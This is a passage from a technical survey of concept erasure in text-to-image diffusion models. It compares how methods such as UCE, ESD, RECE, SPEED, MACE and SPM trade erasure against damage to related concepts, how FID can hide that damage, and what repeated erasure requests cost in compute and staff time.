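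The direction for "cat" contains what is specific to cats, but also features shared with other animals, such as fur, whiskers and four legs. The value vector for "tiger" has a large component along this direction, so erasing "cat" also removes part of "tiger". The vector for "house" has almost no component along it and barely changes. Upman and colleagues reduce the damage by using a few concepts that the model should keep when they calculate the direction. A single setting controls the trade-off between preservation and erasure.

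Fine-tuning has no explicit direction $d$, but it changes weights that similar concepts share, so the same reasoning probably applies. Restricting the edit to the part of the picture where the target appears does not solve the problem either, because, as *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points out, this determines where to erase but not which meanings to preserve. According to *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), training on pictures of the target may also make the model lose unrelated concepts that share the target's shape or pose.

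### Protecting neighbours can bring the target back

To protect neighbouring concepts when erasing "cat", Amara and colleagues added similar animals, such as tiger and panther, to the retain set one by one. The protected animals looked better, though still worse than before erasure, and some distortions remained. Adding unrelated concepts such as "house" and "boat" did not prevent the distortions.

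However, as they protected more animals that resemble cats, cats increasingly reappeared in the model's pictures. This makes sense if cats and tigers share most of their features, because a model that must still draw tigers, panthers and lynxes has to keep nearly everything it needs to draw a cat. The evidence is sample pictures, which show the direction of the trade-off but not its size. A developer who protects similar concepts should therefore check after each addition whether the erased one has returned.

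Anchors did not reliably help. Amara and colleagues used "Post-Impressionism" as the anchor for Van Gogh and "Internet meme" for Grumpy Cat, and the model still drew related concepts poorly. Both anchors are broad categories, whereas *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* got its best results with concepts closely related to the erased one, so the two findings do not conflict.

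Erasing the target together with its synonyms worked better than erasing it alone or with unrelated concepts. For similar objects, the average artifact score was 78.3 with synonyms, 71.9 for the target alone, and 71.4 with unrelated concepts. So a request to remove "cat" should probably include "kitten" and "tabby" from the start. The result doesn't show that a developer can safely add a long list of different harms, since damage can build up over many erasures.

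### Sub-concepts and stray attributes

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested a different set of side effects. Their benchmark, SEE, uses 79 everyday objects in 11 categories, such as vehicles and food. Each object appears alone and with every combination of up to three attributes (size, colour and material). Each attribute has three options, which gives 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in total. The team generated four images per prompt with Stable Diffusion v1.4 and with versions edited by six methods: UCE, MACE, ESD, AdvUnlearn, RECE (another closed-form method) and SPM, which trains small adapters. They checked the results using CLIP and three models that answer questions about pictures.

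Erasing one concept made the model much worse at drawing concepts it should have kept. As measured by CLIP, the unedited model drew these concepts correctly in 92.2% of images, compared with 66.9% after UCE and between 53% and 58% after the other methods. The losses were largest for concepts close to the target. For example, Saha and colleagues give results for four methods of erasing "cup", all of which cut recognition of wine glasses from 91.2% to between 41% and 47%.

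Other benchmarks find much smaller losses for unrelated concepts. In EraseBench's detailed results for cats, goats and seals, scores for hot air balloons and houses stayed at 100% under every method. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), a benchmark of 206 concepts, compared randomly chosen objects with objects similar to the erased one. The original model drew each kind correctly in about 94% of images. After MACE, the rate was 91.6% for random objects and 79.4% for similar ones, and after ESD it was 87.8% and 74.6%.

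One likely reason for the gap is that nearly all of SEE's prompts contain attributes, and so do some of its targets. After any of the methods erased "blue couch", the model could not draw a blue chair. Erasing a phrase like this may well weaken the model's response to "blue" in general, which would affect a large share of SEE's prompts but hardly any in the other two benchmarks.

Still, some seemingly unrelated concepts do disappear. In examples from *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024), erasing Mickey Mouse with ESD cut the share of correct images for "king" from 0.7 to 0, and erasing Van Gogh cut the share for "Darwin" from 0.9 to 0.1. These are selected examples and don't show how common the problem is, but a developer would be unlikely to think of testing these words.

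SEE also shows how narrow an erasure can be. Saha and colleagues erased whole categories by name and then prompted the model for their members. In seven of the 11 categories, the pictures still showed the erased category more than 80% of the time, whichever erasure method they used. The model still drew cars and bicycles after "vehicle" was erased, and pizza after "food" was erased. The rate fell to around 60% only for kitchen items and indoor objects. The same edit can therefore miss members of the target category as well as damage related concepts, such as a wine glass when the target is a cup. The result suggests that erasing a general harmful concept such as "violence" will not necessarily remove particular violent scenes.

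The third side effect is that attributes move to the wrong object. Saha and colleagues used prompts that gave an attribute to the erased object and also mentioned a second object, such as a wooden bench and a bird, with "bench" as the erased concept. The unedited model put the attribute on the second object in 35.0% of images. After erasure, this rose to between 52.1% (UCE) and 61.1% (SPM). In the bench example, the cross-attention map for "wooden" shifted from the bench to the bird, and the model drew a wooden bird. The rates were similar on two other versions of Stable Diffusion.

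### Why a good FID can hide the damage

FID compares averages over thousands of pictures, so damage to a few concepts hardly affects it. Suppose an erasure alters a fraction $p$ of the test pictures and moves their feature vectors by $\delta$ on average. If the original model's mean feature vector differs from the reference mean by $m$, the first term of the FID formula changes from $\lVert m\rVert^2$ to

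$$\lVert m + p\,\delta\rVert^2 = \lVert m\rVert^2 + 2p\,(m\cdot\delta) + p^2\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

If one picture in 100 shows a damaged concept, $p^2$ is one ten-thousandth and the last term is almost zero. The middle term can be negative, because the damage may happen to move the pictures towards the reference set. FID then improves even though the model has got worse at drawing that concept. The second term of FID, which compares covariances, also averages over the whole set.

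FID can improve even as a model gets worse at generating related concepts. In Wei and colleagues' tests on objects, ESD improved FID from 42.9 to 34.8 while recognition of similar objects fell by about 20 points. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give an even clearer example in *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*. They measured how often CLIP ranked the right word first among 81 candidates for harmless things that often appear alongside a target, such as the stars in Van Gogh's skies. When MACE erased Van Gogh, the score for "stars" fell from 0.89 to 0.05, while FID improved from 14.1 to 12.6.

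Severe damage does show up in general scores, so a bad score is a reliable warning. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), SAeUron erased its targets in 100% of images, but the average CLIP score fell from 25.8 to 14.1. Two other methods erased about 96% and kept the score above 24.5, so nearly complete erasure does not have to damage the model severely. However, a good overall score is weak evidence that concepts similar to the erased one are intact.

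### From cats and painters to nudity and violence

Most of these tests use animals, household objects and artists because classifiers recognise them easily. EraseBench also includes 12 sensitive concepts, each with a neighbour that the model should keep. The pairs include gun and weapon, fight and boxing, and nudity and the Venus de Milo, but also kimono and hanbok, so not all of them involve harmful content. For this set, Amara and colleagues report only a combined score, for three methods:

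$$H = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{100-E} + \dfrac{1}{100-P} + \dfrac{1}{S}}$$

Here $E$ is the percentage of images that still show the erased concept, $P$ the percentage for its synonyms and $S$ the percentage for similar concepts. A method scores well only if it does well on all three. Each cell below gives the score for ordinary concepts, then for sensitive ones.

| Method | Similar appearance | Same category | Pairs |
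|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 49.3 → 63.2 | 51.1 → 62.6 | 77.9 → 76.1 |
| Receler | 77.6 → 68.5 | 59.7 → 56.3 | 75.0 → 74.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 69.9 → 67.7 | 71.9 → 58.3 | 74.4 → 71.3 |

The methods rank differently on sensitive concepts, though these are not dramatically harder. AdvUnlearn was the best of the three on ordinary concepts from the same category, and UCE was the best on sensitive ones. With only four sensitive concepts per column, a single odd result could explain the change in ranking. A combined score also doesn't distinguish damage to neighbouring concepts from failure to erase the target.

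Wei and colleagues measure the removal of unsafe content and the damage to other concepts separately, for seven kinds of unsafe content including sexual content, self-harm and hate. ESD raised the share of images free of the unsafe content from 47.1% to 80.5% when prompts named that content. It also lowered recognition of similar-looking harmless concepts from 63.1% to 48.0%, but recognition of random objects fell by only about three points. UCE left recognition of the similar concepts almost unchanged at 61.9%, but only 62.4% of its images were free of the unsafe content. Erasing ordinary objects produces much the same pattern.

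Erasing nudity can damage a model's ability to draw people, which matters far more than damaging its tigers when erasing cats. In Kim, Lee and colleagues' tests, which used CLIP for scoring, the score for "person" was 0.97 before nudity was erased. It stayed at 0.95 with MACE and 0.89 with ESD, but fell to 0.36 with AdvUnlearn and 0.11 with STEREO, a method designed to withstand attempts to recover the concept. STEREO still drew people, but they were barely recognisable. The AdvUnlearn figure is less certain, because when the researchers replaced CLIP with a similar network, SigLIP, AdvUnlearn scored 0.80, higher than the unedited model's 0.47.

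Erasing nudity can also remove more of the body than intended. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* measured how much each method reduced detections of breasts, genitals and buttocks, and of other exposed parts such as feet and bellies. ESD-x reduced detections of the first group by 10.3 percentage points more than the second. SalUn reduced detections of the second group by 6.4 points more than the first, probably because it learns from unsafe pictures and comes to treat the whole body as nudity.

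The same benchmark shows why quality scores need to be read alongside erasure rates. On everyday COCO prompts, ESD-u had the best FID of the 13 methods, at 17.8, but it reduced unsafe images by only 5.4% when given a list of 14 keywords covering nudity, violence and horror. MACE had an FID of 51.2, compared with 12.7 in Kim, Lee and colleagues' test of nudity alone. The longer list may partly explain the difference, though the two groups' settings and test images also differed.

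Erasure may also change who appears in pictures. Wei and colleagues measured how much more closely images of "a person" resembled images of men than images of women. ESD raised this measure of bias from 0.005 to between 0.007 and 0.014 in all five of their domains. They also write that ESD increased ethnic bias, but their figures show no increase.

There is little direct evidence on how erasing violence affects related concepts. EraseBench pairs "fight" with "boxing" but does not report the boxing result separately, and the keyword benchmark measured general image quality, not whether the model could still draw subjects such as surgery or contact sports. Developers would also have to decide which related concepts to keep. EraseBench expects a model to still draw the Venus de Milo after nudity is erased, but under a stricter policy the same picture would count as a failed erasure.

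## What does one more erasure cost?

Requests to remove something from an image generator tend to arrive one at a time. *Continuous Concepts Removal in Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes artists who complain in turn that a model copies their style, and users and red teams (testers who deliberately look for failures) who keep reporting new kinds of harmful output. Papers often describe handling these requests as expensive. *EGLOCE* (Ahn, Yoon and Baik, 2026) says that training-based methods "require costly retraining for each new concept", where "retraining" means another round of fine-tuning, not training from scratch.

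Fine-tuning is only part of the work of erasing a concept. For each new concept, a developer also has to prepare material, test and store the edited model, and get it to users. Published figures cover computing time fairly well but the other steps poorly.

### Computing time

Amara and colleagues measured the processor time and memory that four methods need to erase one concept on an A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. *TEA* (2026), which proposes a fast edit to the text encoder, gives its own timings for three of these methods.

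| Method | Time, Amara and colleagues | Peak memory | Time, *TEA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 seconds | 5.9 GB | about 2 seconds |
| ESD | 53 minutes | 9.4 GB | 42 minutes |
| Receler | 59 minutes | 15.6 GB | – |
| AdvUnlearn | 66 minutes | 29.0 GB | 15 hours |

The training costs reported for Z-Image work out to about two dollars per GPU-hour. At that rate, an ESD erasure costs just under two dollars, and a UCE edit costs a fraction of a cent.

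The two sets of timings roughly agree except on AdvUnlearn, where they differ by a factor of almost 14. A likely reason for this gap is different settings, since researchers often shorten or lengthen one another's methods. For the other methods, the order of magnitude is probably reliable, but small differences in timing mean little.

Methods designed to withstand adversarial prompts take longer partly because they attack the model during training. *VisualErase* reports that STEREO, one such method, took 30.0 minutes to erase Van Gogh's style on an H100, a newer Nvidia GPU, while its own method took 14.2 minutes. Of STEREO's 6,600 training updates, 6,000 search for word embeddings that bring the style back, and only 600 change the model.

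Closed-form edits are much faster than training. In *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, a closed-form method called CEASE handles one request in about 13 seconds on an H100, while the training-based methods take minutes. Larger models also take longer to edit. On a consumer graphics card, the method in *Empty SPACE* (2026) needs less than 15 seconds for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and about 60 for the larger Juggernaut-XL. Leaving out the retain set, which protects other concepts, roughly halves the time.

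A quick edit may protect less well. *TEA* reports that adversarial prompts written without access to the weights recovered the erased content in 43.4% of attempts after UCE and 1.1% after its own edit, which takes about five seconds. If that result holds up, a robust edit doesn't have to take hours. But the TEA edit changes only the text encoder, so anyone who runs a public model on their own computer could presumably restore the original encoder.

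### Preparing for a new target

Concept Ablation has to generate pictures of the anchor before training can start. *GrOCE* (2025) reports the time for this preparation and for fine-tuning separately, for ten concepts on one A100. Concept Ablation took 7,582 seconds to prepare and 947 to fine-tune, so preparation took nearly 90% of the total. Upman and colleagues reprint timings from a different GPU with almost the same split, 9,290 seconds and 1,120. MACE was much faster in *GrOCE*, at 389 seconds in total, but preparation still took more than half of that.

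Timing only the training can therefore leave out most of the work. The comparison in *VisualErase* excludes data preparation for both methods, and generating STEREO's images took another 11.8 minutes.

The developer also has to choose an anchor, a retain set and the training settings, though software can do some of this. Han and colleagues start from a standard list of object names and select the ten for which the edited model differs most from the original. A genetic algorithm then combines and varies these names with help from GPT-4, and a language model turns the results into prompts on which training should preserve the diffusion model's behavior. Lee and colleagues use a language model to suggest concepts similar to the target and keep those whose text embeddings are close to the target's.

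Someone still has to decide which of the suggested concepts to keep. If the first settings erase too little or damage too much, the developer must also train and test again. The time for one successful run doesn't include these failed attempts.

### Starting again or building on the last edit

After erasing one concept from a model, a developer can erase another in two ways. Sequential erasure starts from the already edited model and removes only the new concept. Joint erasure starts from the original weights and removes all the concepts, old and new, together. Sequential erasure takes less work per request, but it tends to ruin the model's other abilities after a few rounds.

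Lee and colleagues counted the training steps for both, using Concept Ablation. They checked the model every 100 steps and stopped when unlearning accuracy reached 99%. The last column below, which is not in their paper, adds up the joint runs, assuming that requests arrive one at a time and the developer responds to each.

| Concepts erased | Sequential: total steps so far | Joint: steps in this run | Joint: total steps so far |
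|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 700 | 400 | 700 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,500 |
| 4 | 1,300 | 700 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 1,900 | 1,300 | 3,500 |
| 6 | 2,100 | 2,100 | 5,600 |

Six separate erasure requests took 5,600 steps with joint erasure, about 2.7 times the 2,100 steps with sequential erasure. The counts for individual requests are noisy. For example, erasing the first concept is the same task under both strategies, but it took 400 steps under one and 300 under the other.

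If all six requests had arrived on the same day, a single joint run would have taken 2,100 steps, the same as the sequential total. The other 3,500 steps come from repeating earlier work. A developer can avoid some of this repetition by waiting to handle requests in batches. Two batches of three would take 800 + 2,100 = 2,900 steps, but some unwanted concepts would stay available for longer. That delay may be acceptable for an artist's style, but much less so for a newly discovered way to make sexual images of real people.

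The gap widens as the list grows. Suppose a joint run takes $a$ steps for each concept on the list. After $N$ separate requests, the total is

$$a(1 + 2 + \dots + N) = \frac{aN(N+1)}{2}$$

whereas sequential erasure takes $aN$ steps if each request costs the same. The ratio is $(N+1)/2$, which is 3.5 for six requests and 50.5 for 100. The measured ratio for six was lower because the early joint runs took fewer than 350 steps per concept. Lee and colleagues also plotted the totals for erasing styles, and joint erasure's total rose faster than in proportion to the number of requests, while sequential erasure's rose almost in proportion.

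For a short list, counting training steps overstates the difference in time, because a developer can reuse the pictures from earlier requests. In the *GrOCE* timings, Concept Ablation takes an average of about 758 seconds of preparation and 95 of fine-tuning per concept. If the step ratio of 2.7 applies only to the fine-tuning, six requests take about 5,100 seconds sequentially and 6,100 jointly, a difference of less than a fifth. This estimate is rough because it combines settings from two laboratories. For a long list, the repeated training would still take most of the time.

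Lee and colleagues also tested a third option, erasing each concept separately from the original model and then merging the edited models. Each request needs one single-concept run and a merge, so training compute should grow in proportion to the number of requests. But the developer has to keep the separate edits, and merging can bring erased concepts back.

With closed-form edits, redoing the whole list of erasures takes very little time. *SPEED* (2025) reports erasing 100 concepts together within five seconds, and *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports 4.3 seconds for 100. At those speeds, a developer could recompute a full list of 100 for each of 100 requests in less than ten minutes total. Handling the same requests one after another with CEASE would take about 22 minutes, at 13 seconds each. The 13 seconds probably include fixed work, such as preparing the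 retain set, since CEASE adds only about 2% to SPEED's edit loop. A developer who still has the original weights therefore saves no meaningful computing time by adding each new closed-form edit on top of earlier ones.

### Testing old erasures as well as new ones

After each edit, a developer needs to check whether the new concept is gone, whether the previously erased concepts are still gone, and what else has changed. The number of earlier concepts to check grows with every request, even with sequential erasure.

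Lee and colleagues' protocol gives an idea of the scale. They generate 40 images for each erased style. They also keep 12 styles and eight objects that they never erase, and drawing every such style with every such object five times gives 480 images. After the $n$th request, a full test therefore needs $480 + 40n$ images. Over $N$ requests that comes to

$$480N + 20N(N+1)$$

or 8,880 images for their sequence of 12 styles and 250,000 for 100. At 0.9 seconds per image, the speed in Upman and colleagues' table, 250,000 images take about 62 hours. That is comparable to the 89 hours needed for 100 ESD erasures, and about 170 times as long as 100 CEASE edits.

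CEASE describes longer sequences as "computationally expensive" because every added step requires generating and evaluating thousands of images again. Its sequence stops at 100 requests, and its curves of general image quality have only five points.

Forty images per concept may be enough to compare methods, but they are a weak safety test. If an erased concept still appears in 1% of images, there is a 67% chance that none of the 40 will show it. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% needs about 300 images with no failures. Even then, the result covers only the prompts in the test, and an attacker would look for others.

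Erasing a concept also requires a way to recognise it. Han and colleagues train a new detector for every concept, using 1,000 images that show it and 1,000 that show similar concepts. These detectors were right about 90% of the time on new images. If errors are equally common on images with and without the concept, a detector would wrongly flag about 30 of 300 clean images, and someone would have to check them. General detectors already exist for nudity, but probably not for a newly identified harm.

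### Storage and distribution

Storage is the smallest expense. At two bytes per weight, a copy of Stable Diffusion's U-Net takes about 1.7 GB, and 100 versions would fit on an ordinary laptop. A developer can save space by storing only the weights that changed. CEASE, for instance, changes only the value matrices in 16 cross-attention layers.

After an erasure, a company that hosts its own model can give every user the new version by replacing one file. A developer that has released its weights can publish an updated file but can't recall the old one, so people who want the erased content can keep the version they have. There seem to be no published figures on how many users switch after an erasure, although the benefit of each further erasure depends heavily on this.

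Developers who maintain several versions must edit and test each one, and repeat the work when they release a new base model. Results do not transfer reliably between versions. After 100 celebrity erasures with CEASE, an automated judge recognised 3.5% of the erased people in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 4.0% from version 1.5, but 34.2% from version 2.1. The rate before erasure was about 88% in all three.

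### When the cost becomes a burden

Erasing one concept from one model takes little computing, so "costly retraining" exaggerates the computing cost. An ESD erasure takes about 1/170,000 of the 150,000 GPU-hours usually cited for training Stable Diffusion. Even AdvUnlearn's 15 hours would cost around 30 dollars.

Joint erasure changes this over a long series of separate requests. If an ESD run takes 53 minutes for each concept on the list, 100 separate requests use about 4,500 GPU-hours, which cost about 9,000 dollars. That is a noticeable expense for a university group but a small one for a company that trains its own models. The total would reach 150,000 hours at about 580 requests. Batching would raise that number of requests considerably, and larger models would lower it.

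The alternative that Ahn and colleagues propose avoids training but adds work to every image, which can take more time in total. In Upman and colleagues' table, Safe Latent Diffusion, a simpler method that also works during generation, takes 1.4 seconds per image instead of 0.9. The extra half second per image adds up to the time of one ESD erasure after about 6,400 images. A popular service would pass that number quickly, but someone who generates only a few hundred images would spend less time on the extra work per image than on an erasure.

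Staff time may well be the largest cost, but there appears to be no published measurement of it. The timing comparisons measure processor hours, not the time people spend choosing anchors, adjusting settings, reviewing images or approving a release. Han and colleagues' human evaluation gives a rough sense of the scale. It covered four artists' styles, and eleven people gave an average of 150 responses each. At an assumed ten seconds per response, that is more than four and a half hours of work. Checking a detector's false alarms would take longer. If a developer tested 300 images of every erased concept after each of 100 requests, using a detector that is right 90% of the time, a person spending five seconds on each false alarm would need about 210 hours. Generating those images would cost less than 800 dollars in processor time.

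## Can a new concept be erased without another training run?

A closed-form edit can erase a new concept without any training, but it damages the rest of the model more as the list of concepts grows. Other methods train a small adapter for each concept, or train one network that generates an adapter to suit the prompt. Adapters tend to preserve the rest of the model better but still require training. A network that generates adapters could in principle remove that step, but researchers have not shown that either of the two networks described below can erase a concept it was not trained on.

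### Computing the new weights directly

In cross-attention, a weight matrix $W$ turns each word vector $c$ into an output $Wc$, which serves as a key or a value. A closed-form edit changes $W$ so that the target's word vector produces the output that the anchor's vector used to produce. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, developed the standard version, UCE, from an earlier method called TIME. TIME changed a model's default assumptions, such as that roses are red, and its only protection for other concepts was a general penalty on changing the weights. UCE adds a list of concepts to protect. For a target $c_1$, an anchor $c_*$ and a retained concept $c_0$, it finds the change $\Delta$ that solves

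$$\min_\Delta\; \lVert (W+\Delta)c_1 - Wc_*\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta c_0\rVert^2$$

The first term redirects the target, and the second keeps the retained concept's output where it was. With longer lists, each term becomes a sum over concepts, and the new weights are

$$W' = \Big(\sum_i Wc_*^{(i)}c_1^{(i)\top} + \sum_j Wc_0^{(j)}c_0^{(j)\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_i c_1^{(i)}c_1^{(i)\top} + \sum_j c_0^{(j)}c_0^{(j)\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

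The calculation uses only word vectors and the existing weights, so it needs no images. *Empty SPACE* describes a version with a third term that guarantees the matrix inverse exists. The anchor might be "art" for an artist's style, while UCE uses an empty prompt for nudity.

Suppose word vectors have two numbers each and the layer has a single output, with $W = (2, 1)$. The target $c_1 = (1, 0)$ gives an output of 2, the anchor $c_* = (0, 1)$ gives 1, and the retained concept $c_0 = (0.6, 0.8)$ gives $1.2 + 0.8 = 2$. The first number of the weight change $\Delta$ must be −1 to lower the target's output to the anchor's 1. The second must satisfy $0.6 \times (-1) + 0.8\,\Delta_2 = 0$ to keep the retained concept's output at 2, so it is 0.75. The exact solution is $\Delta = (-1, 0.75)$, and the new weights are $(1, 1.75)$.

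| Concept | Output before | After, protecting $c_0$ | After, protecting $c_0$ and the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 2 | 1 | 1.18 |
| Retained concept | 2 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Anchor | 1 | 1.75 | 1.24 |

The edit meets the formula's requirements, but it also raises the anchor's own output from 1 to 1.75 because the anchor was not among the protected concepts. If the target is a celebrity and the anchor is "a person", the model now responds to the celebrity's name as it used to respond to "a person", but its response to "a person" has changed. Adding the anchor to the protected concepts helps only partly, because the edit must then meet three requirements by adjusting only two numbers. The best compromise, $\Delta = (-0.82, 0.24)$, meets none of them exactly.

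Real layers can take more edits before they conflict, since the word vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 contain 768 numbers, but a long enough list of concepts still causes conflicts. In the UCE paper, Gandikota and colleagues erased up to 1,000 artists' styles, each time protecting the rest of the thousand. With 100 styles erased, FID was 15.1, compared with 14.5 for the original model, and the CLIP score fell only from 31.3 to 30.1. With 500 erased, FID rose to 72.4 and the CLIP score fell to 21.1.

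### Closing gaps and handling longer lists

After a UCE edit, other word vectors may still produce the erased concept. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) introduces RECE, which calculates such a vector and erases it too. It looks for the vector $c'$ that gives, with the new weights, the outputs that the target gave with the old ones:

$$\min_{c'}\; \sum_i \lVert W'_i c' - W_i c_1\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert c'\rVert^2$$

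where $i$ runs over the edited matrices and $\lambda$ sets a penalty on large vectors. This problem also has a closed-form solution, so RECE can repeat the search and the edit several times. In the worked example, the vector $(0.49, 0.86)$ gives an output of 2 with the new weights, the same as the target before the edit. (The retained concept also gives 2, but only because this toy layer has a single output.)

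RECE finds only some of these vectors. On a set of nudity prompts, 20.0% of images showed nudity after UCE and 4.2% after RECE, according to figures reprinted in *UnHype* (Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026). When an attacker optimised the prompts against the edited model, the rates were 70.5% after UCE and 53.1% after RECE.

MACE adds training to handle longer lists of concepts. It first trains a LoRA adapter for each target, using a segmentation tool to find where the target appears in a picture and weakening the attention between the target's name and that area. It then merges the adapters into one set of weights with a closed-form step like UCE's, except that the target's new output comes from its adapter, $(W + BA)c_1$, instead of from an anchor. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that MACE can erase up to 100 concepts at once, but that training an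 adapter for each one takes a lot of computation.

Wójcik and colleagues compare these methods on a list of 100 celebrities to erase and 100 others to keep. The first two columns show the percentage of images in which a detector recognised the celebrity named in the prompt.

| Method | Erased celebrities | Kept celebrities | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 20.4 | 33.3 | 12.4 |
| RECE | 24.0 | 37.9 | 13.4 |
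| MACE | 3.5 | 81.8 | 15.4 |

MACE was far better at both tasks. Only a third of the celebrities UCE was supposed to preserve were still recognisable, but UCE had the best FID of the three methods.

Closed-form edits also did badly when the list included several concepts from the same group. Wójcik and colleagues report another test in which the targets were two of the five classes in each of five groups, such as orange and lemon among the fruits. UCE cut recognition of the ten targets to 2.9%, but it also cut recognition of the other 15 classes from 86.6% to 5.6%. Amara and colleagues, by contrast, found that UCE did the least damage to similar objects, but they erased one concept at a time. The damage here probably comes largely from erasing ten together, although the settings may differ too.

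UCE has also transferred poorly to FLUX, where it cut nudity detections from 605 to 173 but worsened FID from 21.3 to 30.7 and lowered the CLIP score from 30.9 to 24.6. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it cut detections from 743 to 182 with hardly any change in either score.

### Editing only where it does no harm

*SPEED* makes protection a strict condition, rather than balancing it against erasure as UCE does. It replaces $\Delta$ with $\Delta P$, where $P$ is a projection matrix chosen so that $Pc_0 = 0$ for every retained concept. Then $(\Delta P)c_0 = 0$ for any $\Delta$, so the edit cannot affect those concepts. The permitted changes form the null space of the retained concepts. In the worked example, they are the multiples of $(0.8, -0.6)$, because $0.8 \times 0.6 - 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0$. The earlier solution, $(-1, 0.75)$, is one of them.

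If the developer also protects the anchor in that example, the only permitted change is zero, and no erasure is possible. The general rule is

$$\text{free directions} = d - \text{rank of the retained concepts}$$

where $d$ is the length of a word vector and the rank counts how many retained concepts are independent of one another. With 768 numbers per vector, 768 independent concepts would use up all the room. Earlier null-space methods dealt with this by also allowing changes in directions that affect the retained concepts slightly, and the small errors damaged those concepts.

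SPEED instead shortens the list of concepts to protect. It first calculates an edit with no protection and measures how far this would move each retained concept's output. It drops the concepts whose outputs move less than average, since they need little protection. It then adds slight variations of the remaining concepts, chosen to keep nearly the same meaning, and holds some vectors exactly fixed, such as the marker that begins every prompt. SPEED can erase 100 celebrities in a single calculation.

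*Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* notes that SPEED's default settings hold the empty prompt fixed but not the anchor, so the shift from 1 to 1.75 in the worked example can also happen in SPEED, and it can build up when many edits share an anchor.

*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* argues that the fault lies in adding anything to the weights. In its demonstration, halving the key and value weights hardly changed pictures of a cat, while rotating all the columns of a matrix together by a small amount changed what the model drew. Rotating each column separately ruined the pictures. The paper concludes that a concept's meaning depends mostly on directions, and image quality on the angles between them. It therefore looks for a rotation $R$ (a matrix that preserves lengths and angles) that solves

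$$\min_{R^\top R = I}\; \lVert RWc_1 - Wc_*\rVert^2 + \lVert RWc_0 - Wc_0\rVert^2$$

This also has a direct solution. A rotation cannot change the length of an output, so it can match the target to the anchor only approximately unless their outputs are equally long. The evidence for the geometric argument is thin, since it consists of sample pictures of one concept.

All the purely closed-form methods need a name, an anchor and a suitable retain set for each new concept. They work through word vectors, so a developer must be able to describe the unwanted content in words.

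### A small adapter for each concept

Instead of editing the weights, a developer can train a separate adapter for each concept and attach whichever ones a model needs. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, made these adapters, called SPMs, about as small as possible. For a layer with weights $W$ and input $x$, an SPM changes the output to

$$y = Wx + (v_{\text{reg}}^\top x)\,v_{\text{sig}}$$

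The vector $v_{\text{reg}}$ determines how strongly the adapter responds to the input, and $v_{\text{sig}}$ is the correction it adds. This is rank-1 LoRA. The whole adapter adds about 0.05% to the model's size, or roughly 430,000 parameters for Stable Diffusion's U-Net.

Training resembles ESD, but with a chosen anchor in place of the empty prompt. A second loss term protects other concepts, which the method samples from the space of word vectors. It samples concepts far from the target more often, so synonyms can change along with the target.

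During generation, SPM also adjusts each adapter's strength to the prompt. The strength is either the prompt's similarity to the target's name or the share of the name's tokens that appear in the prompt, whichever is larger. A long prompt ending "in the style of Van Gogh" has a similarity of only 0.46, but it contains the whole name, so the Van Gogh adapter runs at full strength. If a prompt evoked him without naming him, the adapter would run at lower strength and might not remove his style.

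Lyu and colleagues' method, SPM, preserved other concepts much better than ESD but erased the target less thoroughly. After they erased Snoopy, the FID between the edited and original models' pictures of Mickey Mouse was 28.4 with SPM and 129.1 with ESD. But CLIP matched only 20.1% of SPM's pictures of the erased character to the anchor rather than to "Snoopy", compared with 77.6% of ESD's. Lyu and colleagues consider SPM's erasure sufficient based on sample pictures.

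SPMs are easy to combine. Erasing Snoopy, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob raised general FID from 13.24 to 13.26, and sample pictures show up to 20 concepts erased together. Sample pictures also suggest that adapters trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 work without changes on version 1.5 and three popular community models.

Each new concept still needs about 1.2 GPU-hours of training. Every attached adapter adds 0.15 seconds to the three seconds it takes to generate an image, so twenty adapters would double the generation time. The adjustable strength also requires extra code, which users of a public model can remove.

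### Sharing adapters between related concepts

The number of adapters normally grows with the number of concepts to erase. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) slow this growth in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* by letting related concepts share an adapter. They group the concepts by similarity and use a language model to name a broader category for each group, such as "bird" for jay, macaw and bald eagle. They train one adapter per group, using MACE's method of weakening attention.

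Erasing many birds could easily damage the model's ability to draw birds in general. To prevent this, Tu and colleagues use the same idea as SPEED. A LoRA adapter passes its input through two thin matrices in sequence. They fix the first so that its output is approximately zero for descriptions of the parent category, and train only the second. The adapter then has almost no effect on "bird", however the second matrix is trained. Finally, they merge all the adapters into the model's weights, which leaves no separate adapter that someone could remove.

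They erased 64 concepts together: 30 objects, 30 celebrities and four terms for pornography. Sharing adapters reduced their total size from 28.5 MB to 7.1 MB. This fourfold reduction matches the grouping of 64 concepts into 16 groups, but it depends heavily on the choice of concepts. All 30 celebrities share the category "person", which accounts for 29 of the 48 adapters saved, while eight groups contain only one concept and so save none.

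The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the concept, and the number of exposed body parts detected in images generated from the I2P prompts.

| Method | Erased celebrities | Erased objects | Body parts | Kept celebrities | Kept objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 9.9 | 7.8 | 163 | 73.6 | 47.9 |
| SPM | 10.0 | 65.0 | 639 | 78.5 | 63.5 |
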